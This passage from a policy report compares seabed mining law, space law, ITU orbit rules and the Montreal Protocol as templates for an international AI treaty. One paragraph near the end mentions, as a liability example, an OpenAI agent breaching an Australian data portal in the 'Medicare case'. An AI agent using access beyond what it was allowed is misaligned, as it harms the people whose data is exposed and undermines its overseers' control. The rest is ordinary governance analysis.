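- Member states had to lend the Enterprise the money for its first mine, or guarantee its loans.
- A ceiling on nickel production from the seabed protected countries that mined on land.
- A later conference could change the mining rules, and the changes would bind every member once three-quarters of them had ratified.

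A company might therefore have had to equip a competitor that its own government had helped to finance, and then share a limited market with it. The US government also thought it would have too little influence over the ISA's decisions. In April 1982, 130 states voted for the convention. The United States and three others voted against it, and 17 abstained, including Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union.

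Several industrial countries passed their own laws to license seabed mining. Under the American law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, the United States claims no sovereignty over the seabed but treats mining there as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing.

### The 1994 agreement

By late 1993 the convention had enough ratifications to come into force, but nearly all were from developing countries. Without the industrial states, the ISA would have had little money and few companies able to mine, so governments rewrote Part XI in an agreement of July 1994. They dropped the compulsory sale of technology, the production ceiling and the duty to finance the Enterprise, and required the Enterprise to begin with joint ventures run on commercial principles. They also let groups of states with a particular stake in mining block decisions in the ISA's 36-member Council.

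Britain and Germany refused to sign in 1982 but had joined by 1997, as had France, Japan, Russia and China. Under the revised terms, the seabed is still the common heritage of mankind, and the ISA must still share the proceeds fairly. This suggests that most industrial states could accept sharing in principle, but not an obligation to help a competitor.

The United States is the exception. It won most of the changes it had asked for and signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate, where treaties need a two-thirds majority, has never approved the convention. In July 2026 the members elected Italy to the Council on the understanding that it would give up its seat if the United States joined, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). Benefit-sharing explains why the United States rejected the original terms better than it explains why the country has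 stayed out for the three decades since.

### Licences, reserved sites and revenue

A company that wants to explore the international seabed needs sponsorship from a member state that agrees to regulate it. For nodules, the company marks out an area large enough for two mines and divides it into two parts of equal estimated value. The ISA picks one part and reserves it for the Enterprise or for developing countries, and the company explores the other. This gives the company a reason to divide the area fairly, because the ISA could pick the part with the best nodules. A 41-member commission reviews the application, and the Council decides on it.

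Reserved sites have given developing countries a role in the industry but little control over it. Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI), which Nauru sponsors, has held a contract for a reserved area since 2011. NORI is a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that also owns Tonga Offshore Mining. Nauru and Tonga can earn fees, but the parent company holds the technology and would take most of the profit.

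Nauru has only about 12,000 people, and its application raised the question of how much a small sponsor must do. In a 2011 advisory opinion, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that a sponsor must pass suitable laws and enforce them with care, but is not automatically liable for damage its contractor causes. The same duties apply to rich and poor states, since companies might otherwise set up wherever the rules were weakest. AI developers that could choose their own certifier would have a similar incentive to pick the most lenient one. Even with the same duties, a very small state may struggle to supervise a company with far more expertise.

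The ISA has shared no mining revenue because no one has yet mined the deep seabed commercially. It issues contracts for exploration, but it has not finished the rules for commercial mining. Nauru tried to speed this up in 2021 by invoking a clause that gave the ISA two years to complete the rules, but the ISA missed the deadline. In July 2025 the Council finished a line-by-line reading of 107 draft regulations and was still far from agreement, as Bottollier-Depois (2025) reported in *New deep sea mining rules lack consensus despite US pressure*.

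A year later it was working on a third version of the combined text. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, members still disagreed about how to put a price on environmental damage to ecosystems that scientists barely understand. They also had to settle rules against monopolies and decide how to compensate countries whose mines on land would lose business. One delegate warned that mining might earn the ISA "little money", far less than Pardo's $5 billion a year. By the end of the July session, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or precautionary pause.

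Some ISA members free ride even though the organization costs little to run. Its finance committee reported in July that 49 members were at least two years behind with their contributions, and that six of those had never paid anything.

The delay has protected the seabed in one respect, because the convention bars a company from mining until the ISA approves. Contractors told the ISA that they were spending less on exploration because they didn't know what the mining rules would be. Under most AI law, by contrast, a developer may train and release a model unless a rule forbids it, so slow negotiations over AI would leave companies free to continue.

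### Mining under American law

On April 24, 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to speed up licences and permits under the 1980 act, including for seabed in international waters. He also asked for a report on whether an international system for sharing the benefits would be feasible. The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied within a week. In March, when the company announced its plan, the ISA's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, warned that countries would break international law if they acted alone on seabed mining, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

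The legal position is less certain. The United States has not joined the treaty, and a treaty binds only the states that join it. Critics argue that the ban on appropriating the seabed has become customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty, and they can point to the American vote in 1970. But the United States has long maintained that a company can own the nodules it collects without anyone owning the seabed, just as a fishing crew owns its catch but not the sea.

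The applications have since moved forward. In June 2026 a second company, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., announced that it had passed an early compliance check, as Schuler (2026) reported in *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*. NOAA, the US ocean agency that handles the applications, later certified The Metals Company's exploration application. Conservation groups sued on September 30, arguing that NOAA withheld studies and other documents that the public was entitled to see, according to *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, one of the plaintiffs.

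The Metals Company has certification but does not yet have a licence. On November 9 it said it expected NOAA to decide by mid-December on both its exploration licence and its commercial mining permit, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). If NOAA grants the permit, a government will for the first time have authorised commercial mining of the international seabed outside the ISA since the convention came into force.

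The United States also awarded its first deep-sea mining exploration leases that month, but in its own federal waters. A private company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, as Tomassoni (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*. Environmentalists oppose those leases too, but the leases don't need the ISA's permission because the common heritage principle applies only beyond national jurisdiction.

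The applications for international waters overlap about 80,000 square kilometres of the ISA's reserved areas, an area roughly the size of Austria. Russia, China and the African states were among those that protested at the July session. The American delegation answered that its government had so far only announced receiving the applications, and had not approved any or indicated that it would.

The ISA has had trouble even establishing whether its own contractors are involved. In January 2026 it asked 21 of them about anything that might put them in breach of their obligations. None reported anything, and two called the request unlawful. In May, NORI and Tonga Offshore Mining asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber to suspend the inquiry, and the chamber issued provisional orders on July 18. The Council extended NORI's exploration contract during the same session, though several governments insisted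 that the extension did not prejudge the inquiry. Greenpeace said that data NORI collected under its ISA contract had informed the American applications. If so, NORI's parent company has used its access under the common heritage system to prepare for mining outside it.

ISA members have some ways to respond. The convention bars them from recognising claims to seabed minerals acquired outside its rules, so they could refuse to buy or process the metal. The Metals Company also depends on foreign partners, including Allseas, a Swiss-based contractor that owns its mining ship. The Deep Sea Conservation Coalition, a campaign group, has suggested that the ISA might blacklist companies that mine illegally. A blacklist could work much as the FATF's does, by making other firms wary of dealing with the listed companies, but only if the main buyers respected it. ISA members have put off until 2027 even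 a decision on whether to ask the Seabed Disputes Chamber for advice.

For four decades no American company mined the international seabed without the ISA's permission. That is weak evidence that the law restrained them, because mining nodules was difficult and metal prices were usually too low to justify it. The first serious test of the principle came when a powerful government decided that the metals mattered to national security.

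### States answer for private companies in space

Under Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, no state can claim the Moon or any other part of space as its territory. In 1962 the Soviet Union had proposed that only states should operate in space. The United States wanted room for private firms, and that July Telstar, a satellite owned by the American company AT&T, began relaying television across the Atlantic. The two governments compromised in Article VI, which allows companies in space but requires their home states to authorise their activities, supervise them continuously, and answer to other states for what they do.

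Space law makes states more responsible for private companies than ordinary international law does. Ordinarily, a state is not responsible for a company's acts unless it directed or controlled them, although it may be at fault for failing to take reasonable care. In space, the company's activity counts as the state's own "national activity". A separate 1972 convention adds strict liability for damage on Earth from falling space objects, so the victim's government need not prove that anyone was careless. The only formal claim under it arose in 1978, when a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over Canada. Canada asked for about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union paid half of that.

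Governments pass this responsibility on to companies through licences. The United States, for example, makes launch companies buy up to $500 million of insurance against harm to other people, and offers to cover some of the cost above that. The insurance gives a company a financial reason to take care, and the licence lets a regulator refuse a dangerous plan before launch.

Swarm Technologies, a small American company, showed how this can fail. In 2017 the US communications regulator refused to license four of its satellites because they were so small that other operators might not be able to track them. Swarm had them launched from India anyway in January 2018. The regulator found out and settled the case for $900,000, a large sum for a start-up, but it could not bring the satellites back.

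By January 2025 the Outer Space Treaty had 116 parties, including the United States, Russia and China, according to a list from the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS, 2025). Article VI remains in active use. In July 2026 the Secure World Foundation (2026), a space policy nonprofit, suggested to a UN working group that the article's duty of supervision could be a basis for states to share information about their companies' activities. Each government can decide how strictly to supervise its companies, which is one reason the rule was easy to accept.

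### The Moon Agreement and the Artemis Accords

The Moon Agreement of 1979 applied the common heritage principle to the Moon and the other bodies of the solar system. Its parties promised to set up an international system for managing the resources there when mining was about to become feasible. They also promised to share the benefits fairly, with special consideration for developing countries and countries that had contributed to exploration. The L5 Society, a group of American space enthusiasts, campaigned against the agreement in Washington, and the United States never signed it. The Soviet Union and China did not join either.

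The United Nations' treaty record, *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon*, lists 17 parties to the Moon Agreement. India and France signed it but never ratified it. Saudi Arabia joined in 2012, and its withdrawal took effect in January 2024. Listner, in *Four key points regarding Saudi Arabia's withdrawal from the Moon Agreement*, suggests that the country may have joined to take part in any negotiations over property and minerals in space.

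National laws have gone in the other direction. In 2015 the United States gave its citizens the right to own and sell resources they extract in space, while disclaiming sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. In 2020 the United States and seven partners launched the Artemis Accords, a non-binding set of principles for exploring the Moon and beyond. Using the same reasoning as the fishing argument, the signatories affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation", as quoted in Astralytical's *The Rise of the Artemis Accords, The Decline of the Moon Treaty*.

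In October 2026, Vietnam became the 78th country to sign the Artemis Accords (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Vietnam as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). At least nine of the Moon Agreement's 17 parties have also signed, including Australia, Mexico and the Netherlands. These countries can argue that the accords are compatible with the Moon Agreement, because the agreement forbids owning resources still in the ground and leaves the rules for mining to a future system. But a country that expected that system to govern lunar mining would have less reason to sign the accords.

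The fishing argument works better for some resources than others. Taking a few tonnes of ordinary lunar dust leaves plenty for everyone. Water ice is more like a common-pool resource, because it seems to lie mainly in shadowed craters near the poles. The first company to mine a good deposit could use it up without claiming the ground. The accords also provide for "safety zones" around operations, where others are expected to coordinate before they approach. These zones prevent accidents, but one around the best deposit could keep rivals out almost as well as legal ownership would.

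A new treaty on these questions looks unlikely soon. The United Nations transcript *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* records the United States saying in April 2026 that no further binding agreements were needed on the fundamental issues. Luxembourg said at the same session that it was increasing its commitment to the accords but regarded the UN as the main forum for international cooperation.

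The UN's committee on outer space (COPUOS) has 110 members and decides everything by consensus. In *COPUOS at a turning point*, Martinez (2026) describes a June session that ended without an agreed report or an agenda for 2027. One dispute was about whether documents should refer to "developing countries", a term the United States had rejected. The UN's space office is also so short of money that it struggles to maintain the register of objects in space. Martinez thinks the growing membership makes the committee more legitimate but weakens what it can agree on.

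### Orbits and radio frequencies

Satellites that use the same radio frequency can interfere with each other's signals if they are too close together in the sky. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency with 194 member states, coordinates their use of frequencies and associated orbits. Its constitution describes both as limited natural resources to which countries should have equitable access.

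Companies can't apply to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) themselves. A government files the planned orbits and frequencies for them, and the ITU publishes the details so that others can object. Governments whose satellites might suffer interference then negotiate changes. Afterwards, the ITU records the frequencies in an international register, which entitles the new system to protection from interference by later systems. An operator generally has seven years from the filing to start using the frequencies.

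The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) system for registering satellites favours whoever files first, which worried countries without satellites. The best positions for television and telephone satellites were in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where a satellite stays over the same point on Earth. In 1976 a group of equatorial countries claimed the parts of this orbit above their territory, but other states rejected the claim. ITU members later agreed, for certain frequency bands, to reserve an orbital position and some frequencies for every country. Countries with satellites could accept this because they kept access to the rest of the spectrum and did not have to build or finance anyone else's satellites.

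A country with reserved access to orbit would not necessarily launch a satellite, and the open part of the system encouraged speculative claims. In the late 1980s Tonga, which had no satellites, claimed 16 geostationary positions. It settled for fewer after other countries protested, and leased some of them to foreign operators.

Large private fleets have put the system under much greater strain. In 2019 there were about 2,000 working satellites in orbit. By the end of 2025, SpaceX's Starlink internet network alone had more than 9,000. These satellites orbit a few hundred kilometres up and pass over many countries every hour, so each fleet's operator may have to coordinate with others all over the world. Governments have also filed for fleets that may never be built. Rwanda filed plans for more than 300,000 satellites in 2021, and China for about 200,000 at the end of 2025.

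Under the old rules an operator could secure its place for a whole fleet by keeping one satellite in the right orbit for 90 days. In 2019 ITU members agreed that it must also launch 10% of the fleet within nine years of filing, half within 12 years and all of it within 14. A company that filed for 10,000 satellites would therefore need 1,000 in orbit by the first deadline. If it had only 500, its entitlement would fall to 5,000. The rule discourages speculative filings, but it also favours companies that can launch quickly, such as SpaceX, which has its own rockets.

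Operators mostly follow the ITU's rules because interference would hurt their own service, much as networks follow the internet's basic standards. The ITU can't fine anyone or switch off a satellite. In 2023 its Radio Regulations Board upheld Iran's complaint that Starlink was serving users there without permission. The board asked the United States and Norway, which had filed for the network, to stop the service, but the terminals kept working. Many people will sympathise with Iranians who wanted uncensored internet access, but the case shows how much the ITU depends on the company's home government to enforce its rules.

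The ITU also has no authority over traffic in orbit. In December 2021 China complained to the UN that its space station had twice moved to avoid Starlink satellites, and reminded the United States of its responsibility for private companies under Article VI. The United States replied that the risk had not reached its threshold for an emergency warning. Article VI made the United States answerable for Starlink, but it does not specify how careful a company must be, and no agreed standard determined which government was right.

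### What carries over to AI

The table compares the demands that these agreements made on the countries that led in the technology.

| Agreement | Main demands on the leading states | Did they join? |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Claim no territory; authorise, supervise and answer for their companies | Yes |
| Law of the Sea Convention, original seabed terms, 1982 | Help to equip and finance a competitor; accept a production ceiling | Several refused |
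| Same convention after the 1994 agreement | Seek the ISA's permission to mine; share the proceeds | Yes, except the United States |
| Moon Agreement, 1979 | Negotiate a shared system for mining and divide the benefits | No |
| ITU rules | Coordinate frequencies; leave some orbital positions to every country | Yes |

The leading states accepted responsibility for their own companies far more readily than they accepted sharing the benefits of the technology, which is a reason for an AI treaty to begin with responsibility. But the Outer Space Treaty also had the advantage of banning nuclear weapons in orbit. The United States and the Soviet Union each feared what the other might do in space, and each gained immediately from the other's restraint. The Moon Agreement offered them nothing comparable. A rule making governments responsible for their AI companies might be much less popular if only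 two or three countries expected to pay for accidents.

Sharing is possible if it doesn't require a leader to build up a competitor. A requirement to hand over the weights of frontier models would resemble the technology-transfer terms of the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, and would probably meet the same resistance. Reserving some computing time for researchers in poorer countries would be closer to the ITU's reserved orbital positions. Governments that want shared access to AI could reasonably ask for computing time without insisting on the weights, although Tonga's experience suggests that they would also need people and equipment to use it.

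In the Medicare case, a version of Article VI for AI would have let Australia hold the US government responsible for the OpenAI agent's breach of the Australian data portal without proving that the government had been negligent. The government would then have had a direct interest in making OpenAI report such breaches quickly. To avoid the problem between China and Starlink, the treaty would also need minimum standards of care, which would be much harder to negotiate.

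Space law's liability rule would be hardest to apply to open-weight models. Every satellite has at least one launching state, which remains liable for it even after a sale. If a developer in one country publishes a model and someone in a second country modifies it and causes damage in a third, the treaty would have to specify which government is liable. Making the original developer's state liable permanently would encourage governments to ban open releases. If only the user's state were liable, the developer's government would have little reason to supervise releases.

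Compliance is also easier to observe in space. Rocket launches are conspicuous, and telescopes and radar can track most satellites, so Swarm's unlicensed satellites were soon discovered. A large data centre is visible too, but an outsider can't tell by looking at it whether it is training a dangerous model or processing bank payments. The ISA's letters to its contractors are a closer comparison for AI, because the ISA asked companies to report on themselves and all of them reported nothing.

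Neither regime had to govern a technology already in use inside national borders. States agreed not to claim the Moon before anyone had landed on it, and they declared the seabed the common heritage of mankind when no one was mining it, so they were giving up possible future gains. An AI treaty would restrict companies that already have customers, revenue and political influence, and its members would have to accept limits on what happens in their own territory.

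AI is also easier to regulate in some ways, because governments already have authority over the data centres on their own soil, whereas NOAA's critics dispute whether the United States may license mining in the Pacific at all. Governments mainly need some assurance that their rivals will use their authority too.

Part of this difference could disappear. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as data centres. Computing in orbit would be outside every country's territory but still subject to Article VI, so the United States would have to authorise and supervise it and answer for it to other states. The country that registers a satellite also keeps jurisdiction over it, so American law could still apply to the models running on board.

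## The ozone layer

The seabed and space treaties govern places outside any country's territory. The ozone layer is part of the shared atmosphere, but the chemicals that damaged it came from private factories inside countries, much as frontier AI comes from private data centres. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required governments to wind down production of those chemicals. It is the usual example of a treaty that protected a commons by regulating industry.

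### From a hypothesis to a treaty

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In June 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, published the hypothesis that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would destroy this ozone. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam because they were cheap, non-toxic and didn't burn. The gases are so stable that they drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules because the reactions don't use it up.

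The American company DuPont had about 25% of the world CFC market in the late 1970s, according to Dialogue Earth. It told Congress in 1974 that it would stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they threatened health, but for years it denied that such evidence existed. *Du Pont*, a hostile paper by the campaign group Greenpeace, quotes the company dismissing the theory as "a science fiction tale" and saying in 1979 that "No ozone depletion has ever been detected", which was true at the time. Forecasts also varied considerably. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences expected an eventual ozone loss of about 16%, but in 1984 it expected only 2% to 4%.

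The US Congress held hearings on CFCs before the end of 1974, and a White House task force called CFC releases "a legitimate cause for concern". Pielke explains in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that Congress started with "nonessential uses", for which substitutes were readily available. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but the use of CFCs in cooling, foam and electronics kept growing, and most European countries kept using CFC spray cans.

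In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, agreeing to joint research but setting no limits on CFCs. Two months later, scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. No forecast had included this "ozone hole", and researchers disagreed about its cause. On September 16, 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve CFC use by mid-1998. The strongest evidence, aircraft measurements that firmly tied the hole to chlorine, came out two weeks later.

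### Why DuPont changed its position

In September 1986 DuPont and the industry's lobby group dropped their opposition to international limits but supported only a cap on growth. On March 4, 1988, DuPont's chairman told senators that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. Less than three weeks later the company called for a total phase-out and said the treaty's 50% cut was too weak, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

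DuPont said it acted because of the science, and the timing fits. On March 15 a large panel of scientists organised by NASA had reported that ozone was declining over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic hole. But this can't explain the change in 1986, when the cause of the hole was still in dispute.

Domestic regulation better explains what happened in 1986. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had found in 1980 that CFCs were a danger, which obliged it to act. When it did nothing, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued and won a settlement that set a deadline for a decision. According to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, the Reagan administration then knew that without a treaty, only American companies would be barred from using CFCs. The 1978 ban had already cost American producers sales that European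 rivals such as Britain's ICI kept. American producers who expected more rules at home therefore had good reason to want their competitors to face them too.

Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, put more weight on profit. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and international rules offered DuPont and a few other producers a chance at new, more profitable markets. DuPont patented a way to make HFC-134a, the leading alternative, in 1980 and applied for more than 20 patents on substitutes around the time of the treaty. In 1988, the head of its CFC division spoke of "a billion-pound market out there" (quoted in Dialogue Earth).

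However, these substitutes were far from ready. Edward Parson, a historian of the ozone negotiations, told Grist (2011) that the main companies had expected them to cost at least twice as much as CFCs and to need ten years of research, and that industry "screamed bloody murder" at the 50% cut. Few customers would pay double while CFCs remained legal, so there was no billion-pound market without regulation. According to Greenpeace, DuPont had suspended its research on alternatives once Ronald Reagan took office and the political pressure eased.

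Smith (1998), in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, found that the same managers were in charge throughout the period when DuPont's strategy seemed to change, so new leadership does not explain the apparent shift either. Most likely, the threat of American rules led DuPont to accept a treaty, and the March 1988 findings then made a full phase-out hard to oppose. Substitutes made the phase-out affordable and perhaps lucrative. CFCs also brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, so the company could survive without them.

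Like DuPont, other leading chemical firms, including ICI, helped to shape their governments' negotiating positions (Falkner, 2005, *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*). This influence delayed the rules for most of the 1980s.

DuPont's 1974 promise resembles an AI company's safety framework. It set a condition for stopping, but DuPont itself judged whether the evidence met that condition, and took 14 years to decide that it had. The company may have been sincere, but a firm that earns money from a product will tend to ask for more proof of harm than the people the product might harm.

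### How the treaty works

The original *Montreal Protocol* covered five CFCs and three halons, which are gases used in fire extinguishers. Each gas has a number for its ozone-depleting potential, with CFC-11 set at 1. A tonne of the most damaging halon counts as 10, and a tonne of another halon as 3. The limits apply to the weighted total for each group of gases, so a country can choose which gases in the group to cut, and cutting a tonne of a more damaging gas counts for more. The treaty limits production and consumption, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 50 therefore consumes 70. Governments enforce the limits on their own companies, usually with quotas and licences.

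Industrial countries first had to freeze their CFC consumption at the 1986 level, then cut it by 20% and finally by half. Parties soon decided that this was not enough and agreed in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000. In 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996.

They could move this fast because of a procedure called adjustment. Most treaties bind a country to new terms only if it ratifies them, which can take years. Under the Montreal Protocol, the parties can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, and the change binds all of them about six months after formal notice. If consensus fails, two-thirds of the parties can adopt an adjustment, if they include majorities of both the developing and the industrial countries. Adjustments can be very small. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* replaced "three point one" with "two point eight" in the formula that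 limits HCFCs, a less harmful group of substitutes, and cited the treaty's expert assessments as the basis. Adding a new chemical still takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

Those assessments come from three panels, which cover the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and its costs. Many members of the technology panel have worked for companies that make or use the chemicals, so they know which replacements are practical. They also review requests for exemptions, such as those that allowed CFCs in asthma inhalers for years after the main deadline. Industry experts therefore have a formal role in the system, but governments make the decisions.

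Developing countries that used little of the chemicals got ten more years to comply. In 1990 the parties also created the Multilateral Fund, through which industrial countries pay the extra cost of changes such as converting a refrigerator factory. A committee with seven members from developing countries and seven from industrial countries decides how the money is spent. By about 2020, after three decades of work in more than 140 countries, the fund had approved projects worth a modest total of roughly $3.9 billion.

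The countries that pay into the treaty's fund have become less generous. The treaty's technology panel estimated that the fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported. In November the parties agreed on $695 million, of which $335 million was left over from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, called this adequate, although it is little more than half of the panel's lowest estimate.

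The Multilateral Fund's grants often pay for equipment and chemicals that companies in the donor countries sell, and the donors' own citizens benefit from every factory that stops emitting. Paying for other countries' technology may sound like the seabed terms that the United States rejected in 1982, but those terms required companies to equip the Enterprise, which would have competed with them.

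### Why countries joined

The United States had a reason to act regardless of what other countries did. According to EPA estimates from 1987, in 1985 dollars, the protocol's cuts would cost the country $21 billion. If the United States made the cuts alone, Americans would gain $1,373 billion, mostly from skin-cancer deaths avoided over more than a century. If other countries made cuts too, the gain would be $3,575 billion. Such long-range estimates are rough, but even if the estimated benefit of acting alone was 60 times too high, the actual benefit would still have covered the cost. In terms of the earlier invented example, the loss from falling behind was too small to create a prisoner's dilemma.

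The treaty still mattered, because acting alone would have secured less than 40% of the possible benefit. Many countries had weaker reasons to join. Skin cancer is rarer among people with darker skin, and China and India wanted millions more families to have refrigerators, which then used CFCs. A country outside the treaty might have attracted CFC factories and exported their output.

Article 4 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol* restricted trade with countries that had not joined. Members had to stop importing CFCs from these countries, and later stopped exporting CFCs to them and buying their products that contained the gases, such as refrigerators. A country that had not joined but could show it was obeying the limits was exempt from the ban.

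In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argues that these measures changed the incentive to free ride. Suppose, as an invented example, that joining costs a country 10, after counting its own benefit from a healthier ozone layer, and that its trade in the affected goods with each of 100 other countries is worth 0.4. If 40 of the others are members, staying out costs it 16 in lost trade (40 × 0.4). Joining costs 34, because it pays the 10 and loses its trade with the 60 outsiders, so it stays out. If 80 are members, staying out costs 32 and joining costs 18, so it joins. Joining becomes less costly than staying out once 63 of the others are members, and each new member after that makes staying out more expensive for the rest.

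Trade restrictions can fail if too few countries adopt them at the start, so the Montreal Protocol took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the regulated chemicals, had ratified it. The threat to block imports was also believable because doing so protected members' own companies from unregulated competitors. South Korea, a large exporter of refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992 partly for fear of losing markets. China and India joined after the 1990 agreement on a fund to help developing countries comply, so money mattered as well, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the trade restrictions. Every country eventually joined, leaving almost no one subject to the trade ban.

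### Recovery and violations

Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The UN's 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 in most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, as the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) reports in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

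The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to progress because it depends heavily on the weather. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole among the five weakest since 1992. The next year's hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, after unusually strong polar winds. NOAA (2026) reported that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak.

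Recovery may also take longer than projected in 2022. The treaty exempts feedstocks, the chemicals that factories use up in making other products, on the assumption that only 0.5% would leak and that production would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that feedstock emissions are much higher than assumed. These emissions and debris from spacecraft could together delay recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

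The most serious known violation involved CFC-11, which no country should have been producing after 2010. In May 2018 researchers led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA reported that its concentration in the air was falling more slowly than expected. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012. Differences in concentration between the hemispheres, and other pollutants that arrived in the same air, suggested that the emissions came from eastern Asia.

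The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese makers of insulating foam, and 18 companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better than the legal alternative. In 2019 another team used readings from stations in South Korea and Japan, together with weather models, to work out where the polluted air had come from. It traced about 7,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That was around half of the global rise, and the monitoring network was too sparse to locate the rest.

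China raided factories and tightened its controls, and by 2019 global emissions had dropped back to about their earlier level. The treaty's self-reported data had not revealed the problem, and even the atmospheric evidence took more than five years to produce a public finding. Atmospheric measurements still show more HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, than countries report. At their November 2026 meeting, the parties only encouraged one another to share data on HFC-23, and they could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations.

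### The contrast with climate agreements

Greenhouse gases enter the same atmosphere, but climate treaties have achieved far less. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits for industrial countries but included no trade measures against countries that stayed out. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. In *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*, Stiell (2026), the UN's climate chief, credits this cooperation with lowering expected warming from well over 4°C to about 2.6°C, if countries carry out all their pledges. But countries failed to reach consensus on the main political decision at the latest climate summit. A few dozen factories made most CFCs, whereas billions of people burn fossil fuels, and whole national economies depend on selling them.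 For the United States, the benefits of cutting CFCs also far outweighed the costs even if it acted alone, but with carbon emissions, countries are tempted to rely on cuts made by others.

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are an unusually good test of this explanation. They replaced CFCs and do little harm to ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to phase them down. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment, according to allAfrica. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year. This climate agreement works fairly well, and it covers an industry with available substitutes and few producers. Who causes a problem and what stopping would cost them seem to matter more than whether the problem concerns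 the atmosphere.

### The protocol as a model for AI

Lewis Ho and colleagues, in a 2023 paper on international institutions for advanced AI, named the protocol's scientific panel as one model for an expert body on AI. The protocol's adjustment clause may be even more useful to copy. Hausenloy and Dennis warned that a limit on compute becomes too loose as algorithms improve. A treaty that needed fresh ratification for each change would soon be out of date, but an adjustment clause would let members lower the limit every year.

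As with CFCs, only a few companies make frontier AI models, and they depend on an even more concentrated chip supply. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. Members of an AI treaty could refuse to sell chips to countries outside it, much as the protocol's members refused to trade CFCs with nonmembers. By Barrett's reasoning, this would work only if the founding members controlled most of the supply. If China made enough of its own chips, it could stay out and lose little. A chip ban also would not stop people from downloading open-weight models.

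AI has no agreed measure of harm. Chemists can quantify a gas's ozone-depleting potential, and governments can write that number into law. In 2026, METR and Anthropic could not agree on whether one company's models had crossed a threshold the company itself had written. Two rival governments would find it even harder to agree on such a question.

More capable AI models have no cheap substitute. CFCs had none in 1987 either, but a refrigerator with a different gas would still keep food cold, so everyone knew what a substitute had to do. When an AI model is dangerous because of what it can do, a safer model may do less. The comparison with CFCs works better for safeguards. A model that refuses to help with biological weapons serves nearly all customers as well as one that doesn't, and a rule requiring such safeguards everywhere would give companies a reason to make them cheaper and more accurate.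 DuPont and its competitors had a similar reason to improve CFC substitutes after 1987.

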